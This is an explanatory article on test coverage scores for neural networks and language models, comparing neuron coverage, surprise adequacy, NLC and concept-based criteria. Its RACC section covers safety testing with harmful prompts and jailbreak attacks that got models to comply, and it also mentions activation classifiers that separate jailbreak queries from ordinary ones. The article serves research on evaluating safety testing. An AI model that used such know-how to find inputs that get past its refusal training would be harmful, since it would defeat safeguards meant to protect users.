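| Balance | How evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible ones | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

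"Strong" means a correlation of at least 0.7. Many of the other correlations were weak or not statistically significant, so the table is better evidence that coverage doesn't help than that it does harm. Changing the threshold could reverse the result. For one digit classifier under one attack, the correlation between coverage and errors found was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2.

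Some of the negative correlations may come from the method. The coverage term competes with the attack because both make small changes to the same image. The average share of successful attacks fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. But the tests that DeepXplore generates didn't correlate strongly with any of the three qualities either. Many images from DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned completely white but were still labeled with the steering angle for the original road scene.

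Raising coverage can unbalance the network's answers because images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. One way to raise coverage is therefore to make every image look more like an 8 to the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, so the tests covered more neurons but a narrower range of answers.

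### Errors and typos in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, reported a similar study of language models and included the control that *DeepGauge* lacked. They tested seven criteria in 11 settings on Llama-2, BERT and T5, making 33 cases. They counted the outputs of attention layers as neurons along with those of MLPs, and averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in a text. This can hide brief activity, since a neuron that reaches 10 on one word in a hundred and is otherwise at zero averages 0.1. Saturation was a problem here too, as ordinary test texts gave BERT 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5.

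In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. The noisy version had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The erroneous version had small changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage reflects how well tests reveal errors, adding the erroneous versions should increase it much more than adding the noisy ones.

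Erroneous texts raised coverage hardly more than noisy texts did. In BERT-type models, for example, noisy texts raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and erroneous texts by 19.8. The paper gives the average difference across all cases as 0.32 points in its main finding and 0.28 in another passage. The difference was statistically significant for many of the criteria, but too small to be of much use to a tester. Almost all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

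Distributed representation offers one explanation. Suppose an output depends on 4,000 neurons, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If an altered word moves every activation by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output changes by 4,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2. That can be enough to change the answer, but no neuron reaches a new section or passes a threshold unless it was already very close. Measured along the direction of the weights, the same change is 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63, which is much easier to notice.

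### Where counting neurons does help

Coverage was a much better measure of how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two suites, one larger than the other, made of slight variations on a small sample of those texts. The original texts should have the highest coverage and the smaller set of variations the lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of the 33 cases, whereas chance would produce it in about one in six. The differences were also large. For Llama-2, strong activation coverage was 45.1% for the original texts, 36.4% for the larger set of variations and 26.5% for the smaller one.

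A second comparison used categories, such as the topics of news stories. A set of texts from two categories should give more coverage than a set of the same size from one category, which should in turn give more coverage than a set half that size from the same category. Coverage followed this order in 30 of the 33 cases.

So a low coverage score can warn testers that their inputs are too similar. When the inputs have labels, testers could count the categories instead, and Ren and colleagues didn't compare coverage with simple checks like this. Coverage is more promising when labels are expensive, because it could help testers choose a varied set of texts for people to label.

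Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for errors. Their program altered texts at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms. If an altered text raised coverage, the program kept it for further alteration. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

| Coverage used as a guide | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
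| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Together, the three criteria raised the share of texts that caused errors by 4.56 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the same figure, but its introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match the table. The increase amounts to 29% more errors than random changes found, which is useful if the extra computation is practical. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criteria that look for unusually high or low activations accounted for most of the gain.

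*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that coverage also differed between ordinary queries and queries designed to get around a model's safety training. A classifier based on neuron activations distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Much like a probe, the classifier uses the activations from a single query. Its accuracy shows that these activations carry information about the kind of query, but not that a test suite with higher coverage finds more errors. The study left out multisection and boundary coverage because finding every neuron's range on all of a large model's training data would take too long.

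### Wrong units or wrong idea?

These poor results could mean that neurons are the wrong things to count, or that counting parts is the wrong way to judge a test suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspected both. They doubted that neurons are the right units because the neurons in a layer work together and many, such as the neuron for cats, foxes and cars in *Feature Visualization*, respond to a mixture of things. The pentagon supports this view. If a tester counted the network's five concept readings after the ReLU instead of its two neurons, testing B alone would give 20% coverage, which describes the test fairly.

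Even with better units, coverage would not show which combinations had been tested. Testing all five concepts one at a time would bring the new score to 100% without trying any of the pairs that the network misreads. Harel-Canada and colleagues make the same point about a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single image with both gives full coverage without testing what the network does when it sees only one of them. If each of n neurons can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, but a tester who maximizes coverage could aim for just the one in which every neuron is on.

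Counting combinations of neurons is the obvious remedy, but practical versions are hard to find. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a criterion for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers and proves that it is stricter than neuron coverage. To satisfy it for a pair, a tester needs two inputs between which both neurons change sign but the other neurons in the first one's layer do not. Checking this means comparing every two inputs in the suite, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 inputs. Larger combinations can also be too specific to be useful. When Ma and colleagues recorded the most active neuron in each layer of the image classifier VGG-19, 5,000 images gave 4,999 different patterns, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting images.

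Some errors don't show up in any measure of a layer's activations. In the pentagon, A and C together produce the same activation vector as B alone at a strength of 0.62. If the tester has already tried B at that strength, no criterion for this layer can count the pair as new, whatever units it uses. The tester can find the error only if they test the pair for some other reason and know the right answer.

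Ren and colleagues provide mixed evidence about units larger than single neurons. A layer-wide criterion, which measures how activations vary together, ranked the suites of varied and repetitive texts correctly in only three of six cases. Another criterion, which estimates which connections between neurons have a causal effect, ranked them correctly every time. In models of Llama-2's type, erroneous texts raised this second score by 0.6 percentage points and noisy texts by 0.1. The difference is small, but Llama-2's score started at only 1.7%, so connections between neurons may carry information about errors that single neurons don't.

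Counting neurons may not be the only reason these scores are poor guides to errors. Programmers know what the parts of an ordinary program are, yet Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which code coverage wasn't strongly correlated with how well a test suite finds faults. To measure how much the choice of unit matters, researchers could keep the test suites and the counting rule the same and replace neurons with randomly rotated axes, then with learned directions. Bau and colleagues made part of this comparison when they asked whether neurons match concepts better than rotated axes do. Harel-Canada and colleagues and Ren and colleagues showed that the scores are poor guides to errors, but neither group tested whether other units would do better, so their results don't show how much of the problem comes from counting neurons.

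## Does measuring the spread of activation vectors work better?

A small change spread over thousands of neurons can alter a model's answer without pushing any neuron past a threshold. A score that treats a layer's activations as one vector could detect such a change. The two main scores of this kind are surprise adequacy, which measures how far a test's activation vector is from those of the training data, and NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the vectors of a whole test suite spread.

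### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that counting neurons ignores how far an activation exceeds a threshold and gives testers little help in choosing individual inputs. They argued that a good test suite should range from inputs much like the training data to very unusual ones, without going too far. A traffic sign, for example, would surprise a network that classifies animals but would be a useless test.

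They proposed two versions. The first is for classifiers. It finds the training vector a that is closest to the test's vector x, among training inputs that the network puts in the same class. It then finds the training vector b that is closest to a, among those in other classes:

surprise = (distance from x to a) / (distance from a to b)

Suppose the four photographs of rooms and fields are the training data for a dog classifier, and the network classifies a new photograph with activations of (18, 9) as a dog. The closest training photograph with a dog is the dog in a room, at (15, 5), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away. The photograph without a dog that is closest to (15, 5) is the empty room, at (11, 2), which is also 5 away. The surprise is therefore 5/5 = 1.

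The second version also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. It centers a small bell-shaped curve on each training vector, averages the heights of these curves at the test's vector, and takes the negative logarithm of that average. A test gets a high value when few training vectors are near its own vector.

To turn surprise into a coverage score, testers choose an upper bound and divide the range from zero to that bound into equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. For the first version, Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 1,000 buckets and an upper bound of 2, which puts the new photograph in bucket 500. For the second version, they chose bounds by hand, from 5 for one network to 2,000 for another. Each test has one surprise value, so a suite needs at least 1,000 tests to fill 1,000 buckets.

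A bucket records how far a test is from the training data but not in which direction. Photographs at (20, 5) and (18, 9) are both 5 away from the dog in a room, so they fall into the same bucket, although their outdoors scores are −8 and −3.6. In principle, a suite could fill every bucket with tests that all lie in a single direction from the training data.

### What surprise can predict

Surprise is a good guide to which individual inputs are difficult. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added test images in order of increasing surprise, the network's accuracy fell. Surprise also helped separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. The first version of the measure scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on handwritten digits, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.72 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

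These results depend heavily on which layer the tester measures. For one attack on the digit network, the second version scored 0.996 in one layer and 0.38 in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were often less surprising than ordinary images. The results also vary between training runs. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same digit network 100 times, and the second version's score for detecting adversarial examples ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. The first version was more stable. It is slow because it compares every test input with all the training data, but using a third of the training data lowered its detection score by less than 1%.

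A coverage score should describe a whole test suite, and the evidence that surprise coverage does this well is weaker. Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on 100 altered images drawn either from the lowest quarter of the surprise range or from wider parts of it. Drawing from the full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, when about six would be expected by chance. The 77.5% improvement they highlight is relative, since accuracy against one attack was 15.6% after retraining on the least surprising images and 27.7% after retraining on the full range. These results suggest that variety in surprise is useful when choosing training data, but the experiment didn't test whether suites with higher surprise coverage find more errors.

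Surprise adequacy is still in use. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) includes both versions in a toolkit for computing such scores. Testers can choose which layers to use, and for the second version they can set how much a neuron's activation must vary for the neuron to be included.

### A layer instead of a neuron

Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed NLC in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021, published at ICSE 2023). They argued that a neuron isn't an independent unit like a program statement. A neuron below its threshold can still affect the answer, unlike a statement that doesn't run. Neurons in a layer also vary together, so Yuan and colleagues took the layer as the smallest unit and studied the distribution of its activation vectors.

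They illustrated this with three networks with the same two-neuron layer design. Two generated images of digits and one classified them. In one generator, the points for different digits were mixed together, while in the other two networks they formed separate regions. Looking at each neuron's range would largely miss this difference.

They set out eight requirements for a coverage score. Four concern the activations. The score should use their continuous values, account for how neurons vary together, describe the distribution of a layer's outputs, and reflect how densely those outputs fill different regions. The other four are practical. The score should be able to use training data, run efficiently on modern hardware, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and have no settings that testers must tune.

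NLC starts from the covariance matrix. A neuron's variance is the average squared difference between its activation and its mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their differences from their means, so it is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer of m neurons, the matrix has m rows and m columns. Its entry cᵢⱼ is the covariance of neurons i and j, and the entries on the diagonal are the variances. The score is the average absolute entry:

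NLC of a layer = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. Across the four photographs, neuron 1 has a variance of 13, neuron 2 has a variance of 18.25, and their covariance is −9. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 13 + 18.25 + 9 + 9 = 49.25, and dividing by 4 gives an NLC of 12.3.

### More varied tests and more errors

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary test images with noisy copies of only 100 of them. They expected a good measure to give the ordinary images the highest score and the smaller set of copies the lowest. The table shows how much coverage each set added beyond that of the training data, for one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

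| Test suite | Neuron coverage (percentage points) | Surprise buckets | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary images | 2.15 | 146 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 | 426 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 | 307 | 0.05 |

NLC gave the expected order in all seven comparisons of this kind, six with image classifiers and one with a text classifier. The other two scores in the table were higher for both sets of copies than for the ordinary images. This makes sense for surprise coverage, because noise moves an image away from the training data even if the copy is nearly identical to the original.

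The most useful result came from a search for errors. Starting from 1,000 images, a program repeatedly blurred, rotated or otherwise altered them and kept a change only if it raised the chosen score. When that score was NLC, 8,716 of 10,000 altered images caused errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 4,730 for random changes. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. The search with NLC produced more errors even though the random changes had no size limit, which should have made errors easier to cause. Its images also scored better on two automatic measures of how natural they looked.

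Results for language models are less encouraging. Ren and colleagues found NLC, the layer-wide criterion, unreliable at ranking varied and repetitive test suites. It also did not respond significantly more to texts that caused errors than to harmless typos in any of the three types of model they tested. However, NLC changed little when queries were only reworded, as a measure of variety should. Zhou and colleagues found that adding reworded copies of the same queries raised it by only 2.77%, compared with 33.02% for a score that counts patterns of the most active neurons.

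### When more tests lower the score

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, questioned whether NLC is a coverage score at all. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had devised a rival method, surprise adequacy, and a third, Paolo Tonella, had co-written the 2021 review of it. They therefore have a stake in that method, but anyone can check their main argument with a few lines of arithmetic.

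In ordinary software testing, adding a test never lowers coverage, because it can't undo what earlier tests have run. This property is called monotonicity, and NLC lacks it. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. If the tester adds two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite still contains the first two tests and the new ones might reveal errors.

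This happens often, because a new test lowers a neuron's variance whenever its activation is within about one standard deviation of the mean. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, about two tests in three meet that condition. Ren and colleagues saw the effect when they added texts that caused errors. Llama-2's NLC fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, depending on how they had altered the texts.

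Yuan and colleagues knew about the problem and proposed updating the score only when it rises. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and the program ignores +5 and −5 because they would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers on two datasets. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 10.42% below the highest, with the largest gap for VGG16 on ImageNet.

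Averaging causes the first problem. If we add up the squared differences from the mean instead of averaging them, the total is 200 for the first two tests and 250 for all four. Adding tests never lowers this total, and their order doesn't affect it. But repeating the +10 and −10 tests raises it from 200 to 400, so a tester could increase the score indefinitely by rerunning them.

### No maximum, and one layer that dominates

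NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester can't read it as a percentage. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that no meaningful maximum exists and that testers should try to raise the score as far as they can. They pointed out that even 100% neuron coverage doesn't mean that tests have explored all of a network's behaviour. That is a fair point, but it doesn't give testers a way to decide when to stop. The critics accept that NLC could still guide a program that generates tests, and they called Yuan and colleagues' experiment of that kind properly designed.

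Without a common scale, some layers can also dominate the total score. NLC adds up the scores of all layers so that testers don't have to choose one, but in every case that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. This imbalance can come just from the size of the numbers, although testers might accept it if they care most about the last layer, which tends to represent more abstract features. If we double all the weights into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and halve the weights out of it, the network gives the same answers but the neuron's variance quadruples. The critics recommended reporting each layer separately, but then one test suite might score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so testers couldn't say which was better overall.

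### Forty-four mutants against forty-six

The critics also doubted the evidence that NLC identifies better test suites. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance which suites were better and then checked whether each score ranked them the same way. In one comparison, they assumed that 10,000 ordinary images were a better test than 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. NLC ranked the two suites in that order every time, while its competitors mostly did not.

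Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tested this assumption with mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberate faults. A suite "kills" a mutant if its results show that the mutant differs from the original. The ordinary images killed 44 of 101 mutants, and the altered images killed 46. That difference is far too small to show that the altered images were better, but the result undermines the claim that they were clearly worse. The critics didn't state how many altered images they used, so this comparison may not match the original in size.

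They also disputed the assumption that noisy copies of 100 images must be repetitive. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images gave almost the same overall distribution of activation values as the full test set. Copies of 100 images from a single cluster differed from the full set about 200 times as much. This shows that the choice of images matters, but it is weaker evidence about variety, because two suites can have similar distributions of individual activation values even if one contains far fewer combinations of those values.

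### Rotating the axes

If concepts are directions in activation space, a score shouldn't depend on whether those directions line up with neurons. We can test this by rotating the axes while leaving the points where they are. Suppose a test suite gives neuron 1 a variance of 4 and never changes neuron 2. The covariance matrix has one entry of 4 and three zeros, so the sum of the absolute entries, which is the score, is 4. After a rotation of 45 degrees, all four entries are 2 and the score is 8. The score doubles even though the points are still the same distance apart and lie on a single line.

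The effect grows with the number of neurons. If only one concept varies, with variance s along a direction with weights v₁ to vₘ, the absolute entries add up to

s × (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₘ|)²

The sum is s if one neuron represents the concept and m × s if the concept is spread evenly over all m neurons. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, a fully distributed concept therefore adds 4,000 times as much to NLC as a local one that varies by the same amount. The argument for NLC includes no reason for testers to give distributed concepts so much more weight.

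A score that depends on the axes can make sense for an MLP, whose neuron axes are special. But later layers can undo a rotation of the residual stream, so two networks could give the same output for every input and still get different NLC scores from the same tests.

Yuan and colleagues criticized older scores by arguing that these scores wouldn't change if the cluster of points for the digit 7 were rotated by 90 degrees. NLC wouldn't change for that cluster on its own either, because the rotation swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance. The sum of the absolute values in the covariance matrix therefore stays the same.

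Distance-based surprise passes the rotation test, because rotating the axes doesn't change any distance. The density version can fail it, because it first drops neurons that hardly vary. In the example above, it would drop neuron 2 before the rotation but keep both axes afterward, because they then vary equally.

### Measuring volume

The critics suggested replacing the sum of absolute entries with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the squared volume of the cloud of points. For two neurons, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. For the four photographs, this gives 13 × 18.25 − 9² = 156.25. Along the dog and outdoors directions, the variances are 6.25 and 25 and the covariance is zero, so the determinant is still 156.25, while NLC's sum falls from 49.25 to 31.25.

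The determinant can also distinguish covariance patterns that NLC can't. The critics give two covariance matrices for three neurons, each with variances of 4 and entries whose absolute values add up to 16. In the first, neuron 2 varies with both of the others. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent. NLC is the same for both, but the determinant is 56 for the first and 48 for the second.

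The determinant is zero whenever there are no more tests than neurons, because N points span at most N − 1 dimensions and a flat cloud has no volume. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so any suite of 10,000 tests would score zero, however varied it was. A single neuron that never changes also makes the determinant zero. The score can still fall as tests are added, because for one neuron the determinant is just the variance. The critics acknowledge that their proposal doesn't fix NLC's basic problems.

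| Score | Never falls when tests are added | Independent of order | Has a maximum | Unchanged by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of sections of each neuron's range | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a chosen bound | Yes |
| NLC | No | Yes | No | No |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | Yes | No | No | No |
| Determinant | No | Yes | No | Yes |

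Surprise coverage does best in this table, but it does so by reducing each activation vector to one number and using a bound and buckets that someone has to choose. A score can also have these properties and still be a poor guide to errors.

A different kind of volume has had some success. *DeepGD* (2023) treats the feature vectors of the tests as the edges of a box and uses its squared volume to choose varied tests. This measure has the opposite limit. It is zero when there are more tests than features, so it suits small sets. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that image sets with more of this geometric diversity revealed more faults, although they didn't have higher coverage. The method needs no access to the network under test, which suggests that varied inputs can help testers find errors without examining the network's neurons.

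### Why nobody can fill the space

The obvious way to get a score that never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on their order and has a maximum is to divide activation space into cells and count how many the tests reach. With two neurons and ten bins per axis, there are 100 cells, and a few hundred tests might reach most of the reachable ones. With 64 neurons, which would still be a very small layer, there are 10⁶⁴ cells, and a billion tests could reach at most one in 10⁵⁵ of them. Using only two bins per axis still leaves about 18 billion billion cells.

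Rotating the axes or replacing them with learned directions doesn't help, because the number of cells depends only on the number of axes and bins. Most cells also represent combinations of activations that no realistic photograph or sentence would produce, so a tester who tried to fill every cell would spend nearly all the effort on inputs that don't matter.

Any usable score can therefore count only some of the differences between activation vectors. Counting sections of each neuron's range separately reduces 10⁶⁴ cells to 640, but leaves out combinations across neurons. Surprise coverage measures only distance from the training data, and NLC measures only how pairs of neurons vary together on average.

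Counting cells for small groups of axes, such as pairs, is a compromise. The toolkit from Kao and colleagues includes a score that counts combinations of a few features, which come from a separate network trained to compress inputs. With 64 axes and ten bins each, there are 2,016 pairs of axes and 201,600 cells. Each test reaches one cell for each pair, so a suite needs more than 100 tests to reach them all, though a few hundred could be enough if testers could choose any combination of activations. But if the axes are neurons, reaching every cell wouldn't guarantee that the tests had tried every pair of concepts, since each concept may be spread over many neurons.

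## Can test coverage be measured in concepts?

Testers who want to count concepts instead of neurons need a list of concepts and a way to read each one from the network's activations. Nobody has a complete list for a trained network, so some researchers instead use the main directions in which a model's activations vary over a chosen set of prompts, and others use the features of a sparse autoencoder. A score that counts items on a fixed list can't exceed 100% or fall when testers add a test. This avoids two of NLC's problems, but the score's value depends on the list.

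### A list made from a hundred harmful prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, designed such a score for safety tests, which check whether a language model refuses harmful requests. RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria) works in four steps:

1. Choose a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the kinds of harm that the tests should cover.
2. Run these prompts through the model and record the hidden state h for each one, which is the vector that the model passes from one layer to the next.
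3. Subtract the average hidden state μ from each vector and find the 64 principal components v₁ to v₆₄. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation, perpendicular to those before it.
4. For a new prompt x, measure how far its hidden state lies along each component:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Wei and colleagues do this in four middle layers and average the scores. Because the components come from the data, rotating the axes of the hidden state doesn't change these measurements.

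Suppose the calibration set is the four photographs of rooms and fields. The outdoors score varies most, so it gives the first component, and the dog score gives the second. Relative to the average photograph, the dog in a field scores 5 for outdoors and 2.5 for dog, the dog in a room −5 and 2.5, and the empty field 5 and −2.5. In this case the components match the two concepts exactly.

RACC has six criteria. These are the formulas for three of them, with the default settings:

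feature coverage = (components with fⱼ(x) > 5 on at least one test x) / 64

pair coverage = (pairs of components that both exceed 2.5 on the same test) / 2,016

cluster coverage = (clusters that contain at least one test) / 32

The clusters are groups of similar calibration prompts, and each test belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. Another criterion counts the clusters containing at least one test far from the centre. The remaining two resemble older criteria for neurons. One counts the components whose values are among the two highest on at least one test, and the other divides each component's range into ten sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.

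Neuron coverage can be full even if no test combines two concepts. Pair coverage addresses this weakness. In the photograph example, with a threshold of 2, the photographs of the dog in a room and the empty field cover both components but not the pair. Adding the photograph of the dog in a field covers the pair.

### Harmless prompts barely raise the score

Wei and colleagues wanted a score that rises when testers add effective attacks but hardly moves when they add reworded or harmless prompts. They tested for this on SorryBench (over 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories) and ORBench-Toxic (thousands in ten categories). They expanded a plain set of harmful prompts into four larger suites of equal size. "Successful attacks" are prompts that got the model to comply with a harmful request. The table shows how much each addition raised the average of RACC's six criteria and the average of five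 neuron-level criteria, including neuron coverage and NLC.

| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Reworded copies | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

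The clearest difference is for harmless prompts, which raised the neuron average more than anything else did but hardly affected RACC. Questions about ordinary subjects do make a suite of harmful prompts more varied, so it is reasonable for a general measure of variety to rise when they are added, but this makes the neuron average a poor guide for safety testers. Wei and colleagues used the scores to pick half of a SorryBench pool in which half the prompts were reworded or harmless. Of the prompts picked using RACC, 70% were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron average and about 50% expected from random picks.

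The neuron figures are relative changes, and some started from a very low base. On SorryBench, only about 1% of neurons were ever among the ten most active, so a 28% relative rise in that share is less than half a percentage point. Ordinary neuron coverage was already about 100%, so it had almost no room to rise.

RACC also increased with the variety of harms in a suite. Wei and colleagues compared sets of 100 prompts from two, five and ten categories. Compared with two categories, RACC's average was 21% higher with five and 52% higher with ten, while the neuron average was 4% lower with five and 1% higher with ten.

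The evidence that RACC favours successful attacks over other harmful prompts is much weaker. The neuron average also rose more for attacks, and RACC's advantage isn't stable. The paper contains results from four experiments with the model Vicuna on SorryBench with default settings.

| Experiment | Rise from successful attacks | Rise from other harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.63% | 7.62% |
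| Size of the calibration set | 10.20% | 5.76% |
| Number of components | 7.94% | 7.65% |
| Thresholds and other settings | 4.53% | 7.51% |

The last row averages the six criteria at their default settings. Attacks raised the score less than other harmful prompts did in 39 of that experiment's 48 results, which cover all the settings and both benchmarks. Wei and colleagues, however, write that attacks consistently raised it more. Two swapped rows in their tables could explain the contradiction.

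All of these suites test properties that Wei and colleagues chose in advance, so good results show that RACC does what it was designed to do. The researchers acknowledge that suites built this way may miss some failures that a real safety audit would meet. The three main models, Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than today's largest models. A check on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna gave similar results for harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on much larger models. Outsiders can't use it on models whose hidden states are secret.

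### Are the components concepts?

Principal components are directions of variation, and they may not match concepts. If the calibration set contains only the empty room and the dog in a field, the single component runs from one photograph to the other and mixes "dog" with "outdoors". The dog in a field scores 5.6 on this component and the empty field scores 3.4. With a threshold of 3, the empty field would count as covering a direction that a tester might have labelled "dog outdoors".

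Superposition makes the problem worse because principal components are always perpendicular and can't outnumber the neurons. The pentagon has five concepts in two neurons, so it has at most two components. If the five concepts are equally common and occur one at a time, the variation is the same in every direction, so the choice of components is arbitrary.

To show that the components are meaningful, Wei and colleagues describe five of the top ten for Vicuna, including components for deception, violence and self-harm. They base each description on the prompts furthest along that component. But Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions can look coherent too, so a shared theme among a few top prompts is weak evidence. This evidence also covers only the five components described, not the other 59.

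Subtracting the average may also remove what makes the prompts harmful. Every calibration prompt is harmful, so whatever they all share is in μ, and the components mostly describe how harmful prompts differ from one another. A harmless question on a sensitive subject could then add as much coverage as a harmful one. This seems to happen. In one case study, the prompt that added the most pairs was a harmless question about how the model protects users' data from hackers. It put 24 components above the threshold and so covered 276 pairs. Another harmless question, about sexual wellbeing, did best on the criterion for tests far from a cluster's centre. The harmless prompts in the main experiment came from a general collection of instructions, so they were an easier test than harmless questions about weapons or drugs would have been.

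The direction of each component's arrow is arbitrary too. If the first component in the photograph example pointed towards "indoors" instead of "outdoors", the dog in a room would be at 5 and 2.5. It would then cover the pair that only the dog in a field could cover before. Wei and colleagues call fⱼ a magnitude, but their formula gives it a sign. Ignoring the sign would solve this problem, but a photograph of a room could then cover "outdoors".

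### The calibration set and the thresholds

The calibration set determines what RACC can count. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two of ORBench's ten categories, then scored three suites of 100 prompts each. The first suite drew on both of those categories, the second on one of them and one other, and the third on two different categories. RACC's average was 10% lower for the second suite than for the first, and 25% lower for the third than for the first.

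Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. The score did drop, as it should, but a suite with no prompts from either calibrated category still got three-quarters of the score. A tester who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the suite had tested any of the intended harms.

The calibration set doesn't have to be large. In that experiment, RACC favoured attacks over other harmful prompts with 20 or more calibration prompts, but not with ten. A small set does limit the detail, though. A hundred prompts vary in at most 99 directions around their average, so the later of the 64 components may reflect peculiarities of a few prompts. The 32 clusters also have about three prompts each.

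Wei and colleagues chose the thresholds in preliminary experiments, but the same thresholds don't suit every model. For Qwen, the plain suite already had 99% to 100% feature coverage and 100% pair coverage, so further tests could add almost nothing. To address this, they propose AdaRACC, a version that derives its settings from the calibration prompts. For example, it sets the feature coverage threshold so that 90% of the calibration measurements fall below it. This avoids tuning the settings by hand for each model, but the paper gives detailed results only for Vicuna, which didn't have a threshold problem like Qwen's.

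### What popular benchmarks leave out

A sparse autoencoder provides a much longer list, and nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used one to look for subjects that benchmarks neglect. For each question, they averaged a feature's activation over all the tokens, so that long questions wouldn't dominate. They then calculated

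coverage of a feature = (its total activation on the benchmark) / (the average total for all features)

A score of 1 means the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature. Unlike a yes-or-no count, this score distinguishes a concept that appears once from one that appears constantly.

They also estimated how well the model handles each concept by averaging its scores on the questions, weighted by how strongly each question activates the concept's feature. If a feature has an activation of 3 on a question the model answers correctly and 1 on a question it gets wrong, the estimate is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

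Their main analysis covered Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary of more than 45,000 features and ten benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias. Coverage was very uneven. All ten benchmarks missed 314 features, including ones labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Features for politely rejecting inappropriate requests had some of the model's lowest estimates.

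Most gaps in a single benchmark's coverage don't matter. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features, but a language model that judged the features by their labels found only 5% to 35% of them relevant to any given benchmark. Some of the remaining gaps are plausible. For example, the method found little coverage of compilers and computer security in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and none of its 12 projects is a compiler or a security tool.

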